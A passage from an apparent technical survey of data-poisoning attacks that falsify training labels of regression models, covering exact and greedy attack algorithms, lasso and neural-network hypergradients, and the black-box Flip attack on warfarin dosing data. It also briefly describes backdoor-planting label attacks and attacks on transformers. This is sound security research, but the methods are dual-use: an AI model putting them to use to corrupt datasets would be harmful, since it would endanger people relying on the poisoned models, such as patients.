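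The number of vertices is manageable only for small models. With three coefficients and 1,000 labels, there are at most about a million to check. With ten coefficients and 10,000 labels, the bound is about 5 × 10³⁰. Listing the vertices also takes computation, and *A randomized algorithm for enumerating zonotope vertices* (2016) reports that a standard method has to solve many linear programs for each one.

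For a line with an intercept, each candidate corresponds to a targeted attack whose weights change linearly with the input. So the attacker either moves every label the same way, or moves those below some cut-off one way and those above it the other. That makes 2n patterns, or 202 for the lake. In the two-dimensional case, Soltanalian and Mousavi sort the cut-offs and update the total as each label changes sign. On random problems without a linear term, their program took a median of 0.115 seconds for 750,000 variables, while checking every corner took 2.68 seconds for 24 variables.

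Suppose an attacker on the lake data wants to spoil forecasts for the ten winters dated 2001 to 2010, and the clean forecasts would have been exact. Comparing all 202 patterns shows that error rises most when the attacker lowers every label before 1935 and raises the rest, or does the reverse. The table compares this attack with simpler ones and with the best 2-norm attack of the same total length, giving the rises in error in multiples of c².

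| Label changes | Rise in mean squared error, 1900–2000 | Rise in mean squared error, 2001–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise every label by c | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lower labels before 1950 by c, raise the rest by c | 0.75 | 2.76 |
| Lower labels before 1935 by c, raise the rest by c | 0.71 | 3.25 |
| Best 2-norm attack of length c√101 | 1.00 | 4.63 |

Three of the attacks change each label by at most c. Of these, the attack that damages the forecasts most adds the least error over the training years. When c is four days per winter, it puts the forecasts off by about seven days. The 2-norm attack damages the forecasts more because it can change the most influential labels by more than c, and it changes the label for 2000 by almost 2c.

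The box fits inside a ball of radius c√n, so the error from the trust-region solution for that radius is an upper limit on the error any attack within the box can cause. This limit is quick to calculate for any number of features, but in this example it overstates the worst case by about 40%. Another option for large models is to drop the small singular values of M and solve the remaining low-rank problem exactly. When r = 0, a bound by Soltanalian and Mousavi implies that an attacker who keeps only the q largest singular values loses at most nc²σ² in total squared error, where σ is the largest singular value dropped.

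### A limit on the number of labels

An attacker who can change only k labels, each by at most Δ, must also decide which ones. Let sᵢ be 1 if the attacker changes label i and 0 if not. The problem is then a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no variables with continuous ones:

maximise ‖r + Mδ‖² subject to −Δsᵢ ≤ δᵢ ≤ Δsᵢ for every i, and s₁ + … + sₙ ≤ k

The corner argument applies again, so some optimal attack moves exactly k labels by the full Δ. General-purpose solvers can search for it by splitting the choices into groups and discarding any group whose upper bound is too low. This search can prove that an attack is optimal, but its running time can grow exponentially with n. No method avoids this for every instance unless P = NP, because the box problem is the special case k = n.

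Having few coefficients also makes this search easier. The best attack is a targeted attack, so it alters the k labels with the largest weights for some target. Soltanalian and Mousavi's counting argument implies that the number of candidate sets grows no faster than n^(2d−2). For a line with an intercept, there are far fewer candidate sets because the labels with the largest weights always come from the two ends of the input range. The attacker chooses only how many to take from each end and which end to raise, which gives at most 2(k + 1) patterns. Over the 101 lake years, an attacker who changes ten labels raises the error most by taking all ten from one end and moving them in the same direction. This raises the total squared error by 3.40Δ², compared with 2.68Δ² for raising five labels at one end and lowering five at the other.

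If the attacker can change k labels and the 2-norm of the whole perturbation is limited, the problem with r = 0 is sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a direction of high variance that involves only a few variables. Magdon-Ismail (2015), in *NP-Hardness and Inapproximability of Sparse PCA*, proves that this problem is NP-hard and that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in time polynomial in both the problem's size and the accuracy required.

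*The Sparse Principal Component of a Constant-rank Matrix* (2013) and Del Pia's *Sparse PCA on fixed-rank matrices* (2022) give exact polynomial-time algorithms for matrices of fixed rank. The number of candidate sets to check can be small in practice. In Soltanalian and Mousavi's tests at rank two, choosing about 40 variables out of 220 left a median of 128 sets, which took 0.373 seconds. When r isn't zero, the attacker can solve a trust-region problem on each of the same candidate sets.

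### Greedy selection and its guarantee

A greedy attacker changes labels one at a time, each time picking the one that raises the error most given the changes already made. If e is the current error vector and mᵢ is column i of M, moving label i by Δ in whichever direction raises the error more increases the total squared error by 2Δ|mᵢᵀe| + Δ²‖mᵢ‖². Each step therefore takes little computation.

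The nearest published guarantee concerns classifiers. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, prove that greedy label flipping achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible score. Their score measures how well the flipped labels fit a model that the attacker chose in advance, so each flip contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others. With squared regression error, by contrast, two altered labels that push the same predictions in the same direction raise the error by more than the sum of their separate effects, so a label that looks weak at first may be valuable in combination with others.

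A greedy attacker can fall far short of the best possible attack, as a constructed example shows. Ten training records each have a feature of their own, and ten more share a single feature. Every non-zero feature value is 1, and the clean model makes no errors. The validation set has two records for each individual feature and 100 for the shared one. Changing the label of a record with its own feature by Δ raises the total squared error by 2Δ². Changing one of the shared labels by Δ raises it by only Δ², because the other nine limit the coefficient's shift to Δ/10. With k = 10, the greedy attacker changes the ten individual labels and gains 20Δ², while changing the ten shared labels together would have gained 100Δ². In larger versions of the example, the greedy gain can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain, so greedy selection can't guarantee a fixed percentage of that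 gain in every regression.

An attacker can get a weak guarantee by trying a few targeted attacks. For each of the (at most d) prediction patterns uⱼ, the attacker sorts the weights to find the perturbation that moves the predictions furthest along that pattern. They also find the perturbation that makes rᵀMδ as large as possible. They then try each perturbation with both signs and keep whichever raises the error most. The resulting rise is at least 1/(d + 1) of the greatest possible rise.

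Let L be the largest value of rᵀMδ within the budget, and let Tⱼ be the largest shift along uⱼ. No attack can raise the error by more than 2L + T₁² + … + T_d². For each of these d + 1 terms, at least one of the attacks tried raises the error by that much or more, so the best of them achieves at least 1/(d + 1) of the maximum. The argument works for any budget that permits −δ whenever it permits δ. In the constructed example, d = 11, so the guarantee is only a twelfth of the maximum, but the method finds the best attack because the shared feature is one of the patterns it tries.

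The attacker can then try to improve the result by computing the weights Mᵀ(r + Mδ), replacing δ with the best targeted attack for those weights, and repeating. Because the total error is convex, it never falls from one round to the next. The process can still stop at an inferior peak, as in the example, where it never moves from the greedy choice to the shared labels. Starting from several targets makes stopping at an inferior peak less likely.

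## What changes when the learner is not least squares?

The exact attacks described so far work because the coefficients of least squares and ridge regression are linear in the labels. Kernel ridge regression has the same property. With the lasso and the elastic net, linearity holds only over limited ranges of the labels. With neural networks, linearity generally fails, so the attacker has to search for damaging labels instead of calculating them.

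### Kernel ridge regression

Kernel ridge regression can fit curves as well as straight lines. It relies on a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Let K be the matrix of similarities between all pairs of training inputs, and let k(x₀) be the vector of similarities between a new input x₀ and each training input. With the scaling of λ used in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (2026), the prediction at x₀ is

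f(x₀) = k(x₀)ᵀ(K + nλI)⁻¹y

The weights on the labels are therefore z = (K + nλI)⁻¹k(x₀), and stacking these weights for all the validation inputs gives the matrix M. The earlier rules for targeted attacks and the trust-region solution still apply without changes, as long as the analyst chooses the kernel and λ without using the poisoned labels.

Zhang, Zhu and Wright (2018) use the same formula to repair data in *Training Set Debugging Using Trusted Items*. They look for label corrections with a small 1-norm that make the retrained model agree with a few records an expert has checked. For kernel ridge regression, this is a convex problem with a unique solution. An attacker could solve the same problem with false target values in place of the checked ones.

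However, a kernel model can have as many degrees of freedom as training records, so M no longer has low rank. The exact methods for small d therefore don't help an attacker who faces a separate limit on each label.

The learner also affects which labels matter for a given prediction. Consider kernel ridge regression with training inputs −1, 0 and 1, the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − x′)²) and nλ = 1. Raising the label at input 1 by one unit raises the prediction there by 0.48, compared with 0.5 for a least-squares line through the origin. At input 3, the same change raises the line's prediction by 1.5 but the kernel model's by only about 0.01, because input 3 is far from all the training inputs. A label perturbation δ can change any prediction of a Gaussian-kernel model by at most ‖δ‖/(2√(nλ)), however far the input is from the data.

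An attacker who wants to move one prediction should therefore falsify labels close to it. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* analyses the case where m nearly identical poisoned records dominate the prediction. If these records are far from all others, raising their labels by Δ raises a Gaussian-kernel prediction at their location by Δm/(nλ + m), which is half of Δ when m = nλ. The paper models copies that share a false label, but the formula also covers edits to genuine records because predictions are linear in the labels.

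Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, attack label propagation, which spreads known labels to similar unlabelled records. Its predictions are also linear in the known labels. If the attacker doesn't know the true values, Liu and colleagues use the clean predictions instead. The clean errors are then zero, and the best perturbation under a 2-norm budget is the top singular vector, with either sign. If the attacker knows the true values, the result is the trust-region problem from the previous section. Their solver uses only gradients to climb from a point inside the ball to its surface and then move along the surface. They prove that it reaches the global optimum with a suitable start and step size.

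When the attacker can change each label by at most c, label propagation is much easier to attack than linear regression. Each prediction is a weighted average of the known labels, so no prediction can move by more than c. Raising every label by c moves every prediction by exactly c. If the predictions have no error before the attack, this is the best attack, and the attacker doesn't need to search for it.

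### Where the lasso and the elastic net bend

The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. This sets some coefficients to exactly zero, which drops those features from the model. The elastic net adds a ridge penalty. Both minimise

‖y − Xβ‖² + λ₁‖β‖₁ + ½λ₂‖β‖²

with λ₂ = 0 for the lasso. Let S be the set of selected features, X_S their columns and s the vector of their coefficients' signs. Setting the derivative to zero for the selected features gives

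β̂_S = (X_SᵀX_S + ½λ₂I)⁻¹(X_Sᵀy − ½λ₁s)

As long as the set of selected columns S and the signs s of their coefficients stay the same, the fit responds linearly to label changes, so the attacker can use the ridge formulas with the selected columns alone. The lasso penalty λ₁ subtracts a fixed amount from the fit but doesn't reduce the effect of a false label on a selected coefficient.

The formula changes when a selected coefficient reaches zero or a new feature enters the model. Feature j stays out of the model while |Xⱼᵀe| is below λ₁/2, where Xⱼ is its column and e is the residual vector. The fit is continuous at these points, but its slope with respect to the labels changes abruptly.

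In the three-point example with labels 1, 2 and 3, using a lasso instead of least squares makes it easier for an attacker to bring the slope to zero but harder to make it negative. With λ₁ = 2 and an unpenalised intercept, the lasso slope is 0.5, compared with 1 for least squares. An attacker who changes only the last label can bring the lasso slope to zero by lowering that label by 1, rather than the 2 needed for least squares. To make the slope negative, they must lower the label by more than 3, compared with more than 2 for least squares. A ridge penalty on the slope would change neither of the least-squares thresholds.

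These bends cause trouble for an attacker who follows the hypergradient, the derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to the training data, taken through the fit. If λ₁ = 6 in the same example, the clean slope is zero and stays there until the last label passes 4. The derivative of the slope is zero at the clean labels, so the attacker can't tell from it that a larger change would work. At exactly 4 the derivative doesn't exist, because the slope is flat on one side and rises by 1/2 per unit on the other. Jagielski and colleagues set the penalty's second derivative to zero in their lasso gradient, which is correct for non-zero coefficients but not for the dropped ones, which are all at zero.

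Bends can also put the most damaging label inside its permitted range, whereas under least squares it is always at one end. For example, a lasso with λ₁ = 2 and no intercept, fit to records with features (1, 3) and (2, 2) and labels 1 and 3, uses only the first feature, with a coefficient of 1.2. Raising the first label to 1.25 raises this coefficient to 1.25. The second feature then enters the fit, and raising the label further to 2 lowers the first coefficient to 0.875. If an attacker can change the first label by at most 1 and wants a large error at input (1, 0), where the true value is 1, the best choice is therefore 1.25.

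In principle, the attacker could solve a separate problem for each combination of selected features and signs. With 50 features, there are up to 3⁵⁰ combinations, or about 7 × 10²³.

### An attack on the elastic net

Solla and Royset smooth the bends in the learner's problem and then sample hypergradients. They replace the lasso penalty with its Moreau envelope, which turns the sharp point at zero into a small parabola, and add a small extra ridge term to guarantee a unique fit. A feature that the elastic net would drop now keeps a tiny coefficient that responds slightly to the labels, which gives the search some signal.

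The smoothed fit still has bends where the parabola meets the straight part of the penalty. At each step, the algorithm therefore computes hypergradients at several random perturbations near the current one. Under the paper's assumptions, a random point falls on a bend with probability zero. If the current perturbation is near a bend, the samples are likely to include hypergradients from both sides. The algorithm then solves a small quadratic program to combine them into a step that should raise the error on either side, with a penalty for exceeding the budget. As the search settles, the algorithm samples closer to the current perturbation and reduces the smoothing.

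The experiments test the attack on synthetic data with 50 features, of which 15 have a true coefficient of 1 and the rest have a coefficient of 0. The main results use 100 training, 100 validation and 300 test records and are averaged over five instances. The penalties are fixed at λ₁ = e³ and λ₂ = e², or about 20 and 7. The attacker knows these values and all the training and validation data, and can change any training label.

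| Labels used for training | Validation error | Test error | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8.48 | Not reported | – |
| Best of 2,000 random perturbations | 11.3 | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| Attack with 101 sampled hypergradients per step | 16.8 | 13.4 | 34.3 |
| Attack with 5 sampled hypergradients per step | 17.0 | 13.3 | 2.9 |

The attack roughly doubles the validation error, an increase about three times as large as the best random perturbation causes. The test error is also higher than under random search. Since the attack did not use the test records to choose the false labels, this suggests that the damage carries over to new data. In a variant that splits each coefficient into positive and negative parts, the attack is slower and slightly weaker, with validation errors of 16.0 and 16.1.

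Solla and Royset limit the squared 2-norm of the perturbation to 100 and describe the perturbation as 3% of the magnitude of the response vector. The 3% is a ratio of squared norms, so the perturbation is about 17% as long as the response vector. It changes the labels by about 1 unit in root-mean-square terms, while the labels have a root-mean-square size of about 6.

The method's theory requires at least one more sample than there are labels, which here means 101. Using five samples took a twelfth of the time, and the validation errors differed by less than 3% at every training size from 50 to 250. The errors were probably this close because most steps take place away from bends, so nearby hypergradients are almost the same. The convergence proof doesn't cover the five-sample version.

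Even with enough samples, the proof guarantees only that the search approaches a stationary point, where no small change improves the attack to first order. The guarantee also requires conditions that the authors checked empirically. The experiment doesn't show how close 17 is to the worst possible error. Random search is a weak comparison because a random direction among 100 labels has little overlap with the few directions that do the most damage.

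### Making the lasso pick or drop a feature

Analysts often use the lasso to decide which features matter, so an attacker may care more about changing the selection than the predictions. An attacker who can alter every label can drop feature j by subtracting β̂ⱼXⱼ from the labels. The residuals stay the same, so the lasso's optimality conditions still hold with coefficient j at zero and the other coefficients unchanged.

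Adding a feature to the model takes two steps. Let r be the vector of residuals from regressing Xⱼ on the selected features. The attacker first adds a multiple of r to the labels, which brings feature j closer to entering without changing any selected coefficient. For a positive coefficient, the feature reaches the threshold when this perturbation has length (λ₁/2 − Xⱼᵀe)/‖r‖. The attacker then also adds tXⱼ, which gives the feature a coefficient of t. This works exactly unless the first step makes another unselected feature enter.

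An attacker with a limited budget or several goals at once has to search for the best label changes. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, Li, Lai and Cui (2020) use an objective that penalises the square of each coefficient the attacker wants to suppress, rewards the square of each one the attacker wants to promote, and penalises changes to the rest. Each round, the attacker fits the lasso, takes a gradient step on the labels, projects the result back into the budget, and moves the current labels part of the way towards the projected ones.

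To get usable gradients, Li and colleagues introduce a bound uᵢ on the size of each coefficient and replace the hard constraint |βᵢ| ≤ uᵢ with a logarithmic barrier. A parameter t controls how closely the smoothed problem matches the lasso. The derivative of the fit with respect to the labels is then

(XᵀX + D)⁻¹Xᵀ

where D is diagonal, with entries 1/(t(uᵢ² + βᵢ²)). This is the ridge formula with a separate penalty for each coefficient. As t grows, the penalty vanishes for selected features and becomes very large for dropped ones, which recovers the exact lasso derivative. At moderate t, a dropped feature still responds a little to the labels, and the search can use that response to bring it in.

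The first test uses 30 records and 50 features, ten of which have non-zero true coefficients, and λ₁ = 2. The attacker tries to promote one randomly chosen coefficient and suppress another by changing only the labels. With a 2-norm budget of 5, the attack achieves both and leaves the other coefficients almost unchanged. This budget is large, at nearly 30% of the typical 2-norm of the response vector for data generated this way.

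The attack's success also depends on which norm limits the label changes. With a 2-norm limit of 5, the attacker's objective (where lower is better) reaches −2.88, which requires the promoted coefficient to be at least 2.4 in magnitude. With a 1-norm limit of 5, which is much tighter, the objective reaches only 0.0095.

In another label-only example, a receiver uses 30 sensors to find the directions of four signal sources among 50 possible directions. It uses the group lasso, which keeps or drops coefficients in groups, here the real and imaginary parts of each source. The attacker hides a real source and creates a false one by changing each part of each measurement by at most 1.5. Li and colleagues say the altered measurements look like ordinary noise and would be hard to detect. But the limit of 1.5 is 15 times the standard deviation of the simulated noise, so an operator who knew the noise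 level might well notice.

These are single demonstrations on simulated data with a fixed λ₁. The paper's examples with real data, on petrol octane ratings and the climate of Brazil, alter the features as well as the labels, so they don't show what altering the labels alone could do.

### Neural networks and other differentiable models

A neural network has no closed-form fit, but an attacker can estimate how its trained parameters respond to a small change in a label. Suppose the learner minimises

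L(θ) = (1/2n) Σ (f(xᵢ, θ) − yᵢ)² + a penalty on θ

and reaches a minimum θ̂, where the gradient of L is zero. If label i changes slightly, the parameters must shift so that the gradient stays at zero. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to the parameters, and let ∇f(xᵢ) be the derivative of the prediction at xᵢ with respect to the parameters. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition with respect to yᵢ gives

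H(∂θ̂/∂yᵢ) − (1/n)∇f(xᵢ) = 0, so ∂θ̂/∂yᵢ = (1/n)H⁻¹∇f(xᵢ)

This is an application of the implicit function theorem. If the attacker's objective is R(θ̂), the chain rule gives the hypergradient for that label:

∂R/∂yᵢ = (1/n)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀH⁻¹∇R

The attacker solves one linear system, Hv = ∇R, then computes each label's hypergradient with one dot product. For a linear model and a linear target, this hypergradient equals the weight zᵢ from the earlier formula. For a network, it shows which labels to move and in which direction, but it changes as the labels change. The attacker therefore moves the labels slightly, retrains the network and recalculates the hypergradient.

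Zhang and colleagues state that this derivation requires the learner's objective to be strongly convex and twice differentiable, with an invertible Hessian. Neural networks usually don't meet these conditions. For example, if a network has more parameters than training records, no penalty and a perfect fit to every label, its Hessian is singular. Many sets of parameters then fit equally well, and the formula can't determine which one training would reach after a label changes. Attackers can add a small multiple of the identity to H to make it invertible, but the result is then only an approximation.

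Another obstacle is that inverting the Hessian, H, takes a lot of computation, as Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out. For a network with a million parameters, H has 10¹² entries. Attackers can avoid forming it by solving the linear system approximately, using only products of H with vectors.

The alternative is to differentiate through the training steps themselves. If the learner uses gradient descent with step size η, and Jₜ is the derivative of the parameters with respect to the labels after t steps, then

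Jₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)Jₜ + (η/n)Gₜᵀ

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t and row i of Gₜ is ∇f(xᵢ) at that step. J starts at zero because the initial parameters don't depend on the labels. If training converges to a minimum with an invertible Hessian, J normally converges to the derivative from the implicit function theorem.

Differentiating through the training steps and using the implicit formula can give very different results when training stops early. In the three-point example, each unit added to the last label raises the slope by 1/2 if least squares is trained to convergence, but by only about 1/4 after ten gradient steps of size 0.1 starting from zero. Differentiating through those steps gives about 1/4, which is correct for the model the victim would use. The implicit formula gives 1/2 because it assumes training has converged.

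That accuracy requires the attacker to know the initial parameters, the step sizes and the order in which the learner processes the data. The usual reverse calculation also requires storing the intermediate parameters from every step or recomputing them. The implicit method needs only the final model and its Hessian, so it suits learners that train to convergence.

Neither method guarantees the best attack, because following a hypergradient can lead to a local maximum that isn't the highest, as it can even with least squares. The attack may also fail on the victim's network, which may start from different random parameters and settle on a different fit. The attacker can test this by retraining several times on the false labels. A failed search doesn't show that the model is safe, since a better set of labels may exist.

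There is little evidence on how well label-only attacks work against neural regressors. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues believe they are the first to study optimal indiscriminate attacks on neural networks in regression, but their attacker can alter features as well as labels.

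## How much damage can an attacker do without seeing the model or its data?

All the attacks described so far require the attacker to know the training features, and most also require knowing the kind of model being trained. Someone who contributes records to a shared medical dataset may know neither the other records nor the kind of model the analyst will fit. Müller and colleagues designed an attack called Flip for this situation. The attacker needs a substitute dataset, meaning records from the same field as the victim's, and must know what range of labels would look believable.

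### How Flip chooses its false labels

Suppose the attacker can contribute p records. Flip has three steps:

1. For each substitute record, calculate how much room its label has to move, which is the distance to the farther end of the believable range.
2. Select the p records whose labels have the most room.
3. Copy the features of each selected record, set the label to the farther end of the range, and add the result to the training set.

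Here is the calculation for six substitute labels when the range is 0 to 1 and p = 3.

| True label | Room to move | False label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Not selected |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | Not selected |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | Not selected |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The published algorithm decides which way to move each label by comparing it with half the width of the label range. Half the width equals the midpoint only if the range starts at zero, as it does in the experiments, which scale all labels to between 0 and 1. For a range of 20 to 100, half the width is 40, but the attacker should compare labels with the midpoint, 60.

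Jagielski and colleagues had already used nearly the same rule, which they call boundary flipping, to set the starting labels for a gradient search. They picked the records at random, whereas Flip picks the records whose labels can move farthest.

### Adding false records compared with changing labels

Flip adds records and leaves the existing ones unchanged, so strictly speaking it is an insertion attack. But it produces the same training data as a label-only attack on a slightly larger dataset that already contained the attacker's records with their true labels. The only difference is the baseline, because a label-only comparison would train the clean model on those correctly labelled records, while Müller and colleagues leave them out. This should make little difference, since the attacker adds only a few per cent of the records.

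If the attacker copied records that the victim also held, the correctly labelled originals would partly offset the falsely labelled copies. The experiments avoid this by keeping the attacker's substitute records separate from the victim's training records.

### Tests on 26 datasets

Müller and colleagues split each of 26 datasets at random into 25% substitute data, 60% training data and 15% test data. The datasets have between 2 and 248 features and at least 1,000 records, and the researchers sampled the largest down to 10,000. They used poisoning rates from 0 to 10% in steps of two percentage points.

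Four of the seven learners are linear: ridge regression, the lasso, the elastic net and Huber regression, which limits the influence of large residuals. The other three are nonlinear: a neural network, kernel ridge regression and support vector regression, a kernel method that also limits the influence of large residuals. The researchers tune each learner by cross-validation on the poisoned data, as an analyst unaware of the attack would.

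Averaged over the datasets, the mean squared error of most learners is about 0.003 on clean data and doubles when 4% of the records are false. Shifting every prediction by about 5.5% of the label range, in a direction unrelated to the existing errors, would add the same 0.003. The error rises much less for Huber regression and support vector regression.

The random split favours the attacker because it makes the substitute records resemble the victim's, whereas a real attacker might hold records from a hospital with different patients. The attacker also has many records to choose from. At a 2% poisoning rate, Flip uses only about one in twenty of the substitute records, those with the most extreme labels.

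### The warfarin case and the 150% figure

In the medical test, the model predicts a patient's therapeutic dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Too much causes bleeding and too little allows clots. The attack adds 2% of false records, slightly more than the 1.7% that each of the dataset's 59 contributors supplied on average. The table gives the mean absolute error (the average size of the errors, regardless of sign) and the fall in the number of patients whose predicted dose is within 20% of the correct one.

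| Learner | Error, clean data | Error, 2% false records | Rise in error | Fall in acceptable doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber regression | 8.40 | 8.46 | 1% | −1% |
| Kernel ridge | 8.41 | 10.98 | 31% | 21% |
| Lasso | 8.49 | 11.20 | 32% | 22% |
| Ridge | 8.49 | 10.99 | 29% | 22% |
| Elastic net | 8.52 | 11.07 | 30% | 21% |
| Neural network | 10.05 | 12.33 | 23% | 11% |
| Support vector regression | 10.85 | 12.52 | 15% | 14% |

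The errors have no stated unit, but they are probably in milligrams per week, the unit Jagielski and colleagues use for predicted warfarin doses. The attack has almost no effect on Huber regression, even without iTrim, the filtering defence that the same paper proposes.

The paper's best-known result is that mean squared error "increases to 150 percent" when the attacker adds 2% false records. The conference version by Müller and colleagues has the same wording. Read literally, it means 1.5 times the error of a model trained on clean data. The abstract links this figure to the medical case, but the warfarin tables contain no mean squared errors. They show a median rise of 29% in mean absolute error. If every individual error had grown by 29%, mean squared error would be about 166% of its clean value, so 150% is plausible for warfarin. The figure also fits the average over all 26 datasets,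 where most learners' error grows roughly in a straight line and doubles at 4% false records, which implies 150% at 2%.

Müller and colleagues conclude that a single contributor could do this much damage, but their experiment gives the attacker more records than a typical contributor has. An average contributor holds about 94 of the 5,528 records. If the warfarin test used the same split as the others, the attacker had about 1,380 to choose from. An average contributor who falsified every label for their own patients would still alter less than 2% of the labels, and could not pick the ones that can be changed the most.

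### Why extreme labels work without a model

An attacker doesn't need to see the model to know how far to move a label. Under least squares with a separate limit on each label, there is always a most damaging attack that puts every label at one end or the other of its range. Jagielski and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their gradient, which moves a false label further from the clean model's prediction at every step. They also tested different starting labels on a lasso model of house prices with 20% of the training data poisoned. The mean squared error reached 0.054 when each false label started as one minus the true label, and 0.172 when it started at the end of the range farther from the true label. In both runs, the search then adjusted the features but not the labels.

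Choosing which way to move each label is harder, and Flip uses the true label as a guide. If large houses usually sell for high prices, Flip adds large houses with the lowest price and small houses with the highest. These records contradict the relationship between size and price, whatever method the learner uses, and they flatten the fitted line. If most labels lie near the bottom of the range, as can happen with doses or prices, Flip sets most of the false labels to the top and the predictions rise instead.

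### Where Flip falls short of the best attack

Flip can come close to the best label-only attack when labels follow the features closely. Suppose 11 records have inputs 0 to 10 and labels equal to a tenth of the input, and the attacker can overwrite two labels with any values between 0 and 1. Flip swaps the labels at the two ends, which raises the total squared error of a least-squares line over these inputs by 0.91. The best attack raises the two lowest labels to 1 (or lowers the two highest to 0), which increases the error by 1.00. If the attacker can overwrite four labels, Flip is the best attack.

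The rule works less well when extreme labels belong to ordinary inputs. Every label can move by at least half the range, so one label can move at most twice as far as another, but their weights can differ by much more. Suppose that, among the same 11 inputs, the record at input 5 has label 0.1 and the record at input 10 has label 0.5. Flip picks the first because its label can move by 0.9, and the second by only 0.5. But altering the first label adds only 0.074 to the total squared error and leaves the slope unchanged, while altering the second adds 0.080 and tilts the line.

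Flip ignores the features when it selects records, although the attacker has them. An attacker who guesses that the learner uses least squares can do more damage by using the features, and can also target a chosen coefficient or prediction, which Flip can't do. To calculate the weight of each falsified label, the attacker needs only that record's features and XᵀX, which they can estimate up to a scale factor from m substitute records.

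How much this estimate weakens the attack depends on the ratio of features (d) to substitute records (m). If the features are normally distributed with mean zero, the training set is large and the budget limits the 2-norm of the label changes, the attacker achieves on average about √(1 − d/m) of the largest possible shift. That is 71% with twice as many substitute records as features, and 95% with ten times as many. Against least squares, then, an attacker with plenty of similar data gains little from seeing the victim's other records.

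No published experiment compares Flip with an optimised label-only attack on the same regression data, so its shortfall in practice is unknown.

### Transfer between datasets and between learners

An attack transfers if false data prepared for one model or dataset also damages another. Jagielski and colleagues tested transfer between datasets by preparing poisoned records on substitute data, then using them against the real training set with the same learner. In ten of twelve comparisons, the resulting error was between 0.89 and 1.30 times that of an attack prepared on the real data. The other two ratios, both for house prices, were 0.48 and 1.78. Ratios well above 1 suggest that some of the gradient searches on the real data had stopped at a local maximum. These attacks altered features as well as labels, so they are only indirect evidence about label-only attacks.

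To test whether Flip transfers between learners, Müller and colleagues made one set of false records for each dataset and poisoning rate and used it against all seven learners. On the warfarin dataset, the same records raised the error of six learners, including all three nonlinear ones, by 15% to 32%. Flip copies the features of genuine records, which probably explains much of this. Its false records lie among the genuine ones, where no smooth function can fit both. StatP, an earlier attack that places invented records at extreme feature values, barely affects nonlinear learners because they can fit both the distant false records and the genuine ones.

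Studies of classifiers also find that false labels prepared on one model can work against another. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (2017) notes that earlier label attacks assumed full knowledge of the victim's model, which is usually hidden. Its attacker prepares the labels on a substitute model, and linear substitutes worked significantly better than nonlinear ones. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023) presents an unrelated attack, also called FLIP, that alters only the labels of training images to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the classifier give the answer the attacker wants. The attack still works when the victim's network architecture and training method differ from those the attacker prepared for, although one family of networks requires more false labels.

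### Later tests on regression

The results for Flip date from 2020, and later work has not repeated them with stronger label-only attacks. *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience* (2020) also gives its attacker a substitute dataset from the same distribution, but the attacker adds poisoned records to the training data for linear regression, and the paper doesn't measure the effect of altering labels alone.

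Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, define a separate attack on labels. It targets transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, which read regression examples in a prompt and predict the next value without retraining. The attacker uses full access to one model to prepare the false examples. Attacks of this kind transfer poorly between larger transformers that differ only in their random initial weights, and between transformers and least squares. Two models can therefore predict clean data equally well and still be vulnerable to different false examples. Poor transfer may be less of a problem for Flip, which isn't tailored to any model, but nobody has tested it on these transformers.

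In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025), the attacker plants a backdoor in a linear regression by adding a single record. The proof assumes the attacker can query the poisoned model. In experiments, an attacker without that access does about as well by using known labels in place of the model's predictions. However, this is not a label-only attack, because the attacker also chooses the added record's features and the backdoor depends on them.

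*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, from 2025, comes closest to this setting, but it studies attacks on classifiers rather than regression models. Its attacker can change only labels and knows that the model is linear, but doesn't know its weights, loss function or training procedure. In 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues described Flip as a label-manipulation attack with limited knowledge, but their own attack is neither label-only nor black-box.

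None of these later studies isolates the effect of false training labels on a regression model that the attacker can't see. The 2020 experiments remain the most direct evidence, but they don't include decision-tree ensembles, which analysts often use for data of this kind.

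## How much more can an attacker do by altering features too?

Altering features as well as labels lets an attacker choose the direction in which the coefficients move and give a false label more leverage than any genuine record has. How much this helps the attacker depends on how tight the limits on labels and features are.

### Choosing a direction

If an attacker changes one label of a least-squares model by δ, the coefficients shift by δ(XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ. The features fix the direction of this shift, so the attacker can choose only its size and sign. With k labels, the attacker can combine at most k such directions. In the three-point example, raising the last label moves both the intercept and the slope, so the attacker can't use that label to raise the slope alone.

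An attacker who invents a record can choose the direction. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* gives the coefficient shift that a new record with features x₀ and label y₀ causes:

(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀ · r₀/(1 + h₀), where r₀ = y₀ − x₀ᵀβ̂ and h₀ = x₀ᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x₀

Here r₀ is the gap between the false label and the clean model's prediction. The new record's leverage in the enlarged training set is h₀/(1 + h₀). To move the coefficients in direction v, the attacker sets x₀ to a multiple of XᵀXv. If the model has an intercept, one entry of x₀ must equal 1, so the attacker can match some directions only approximately.

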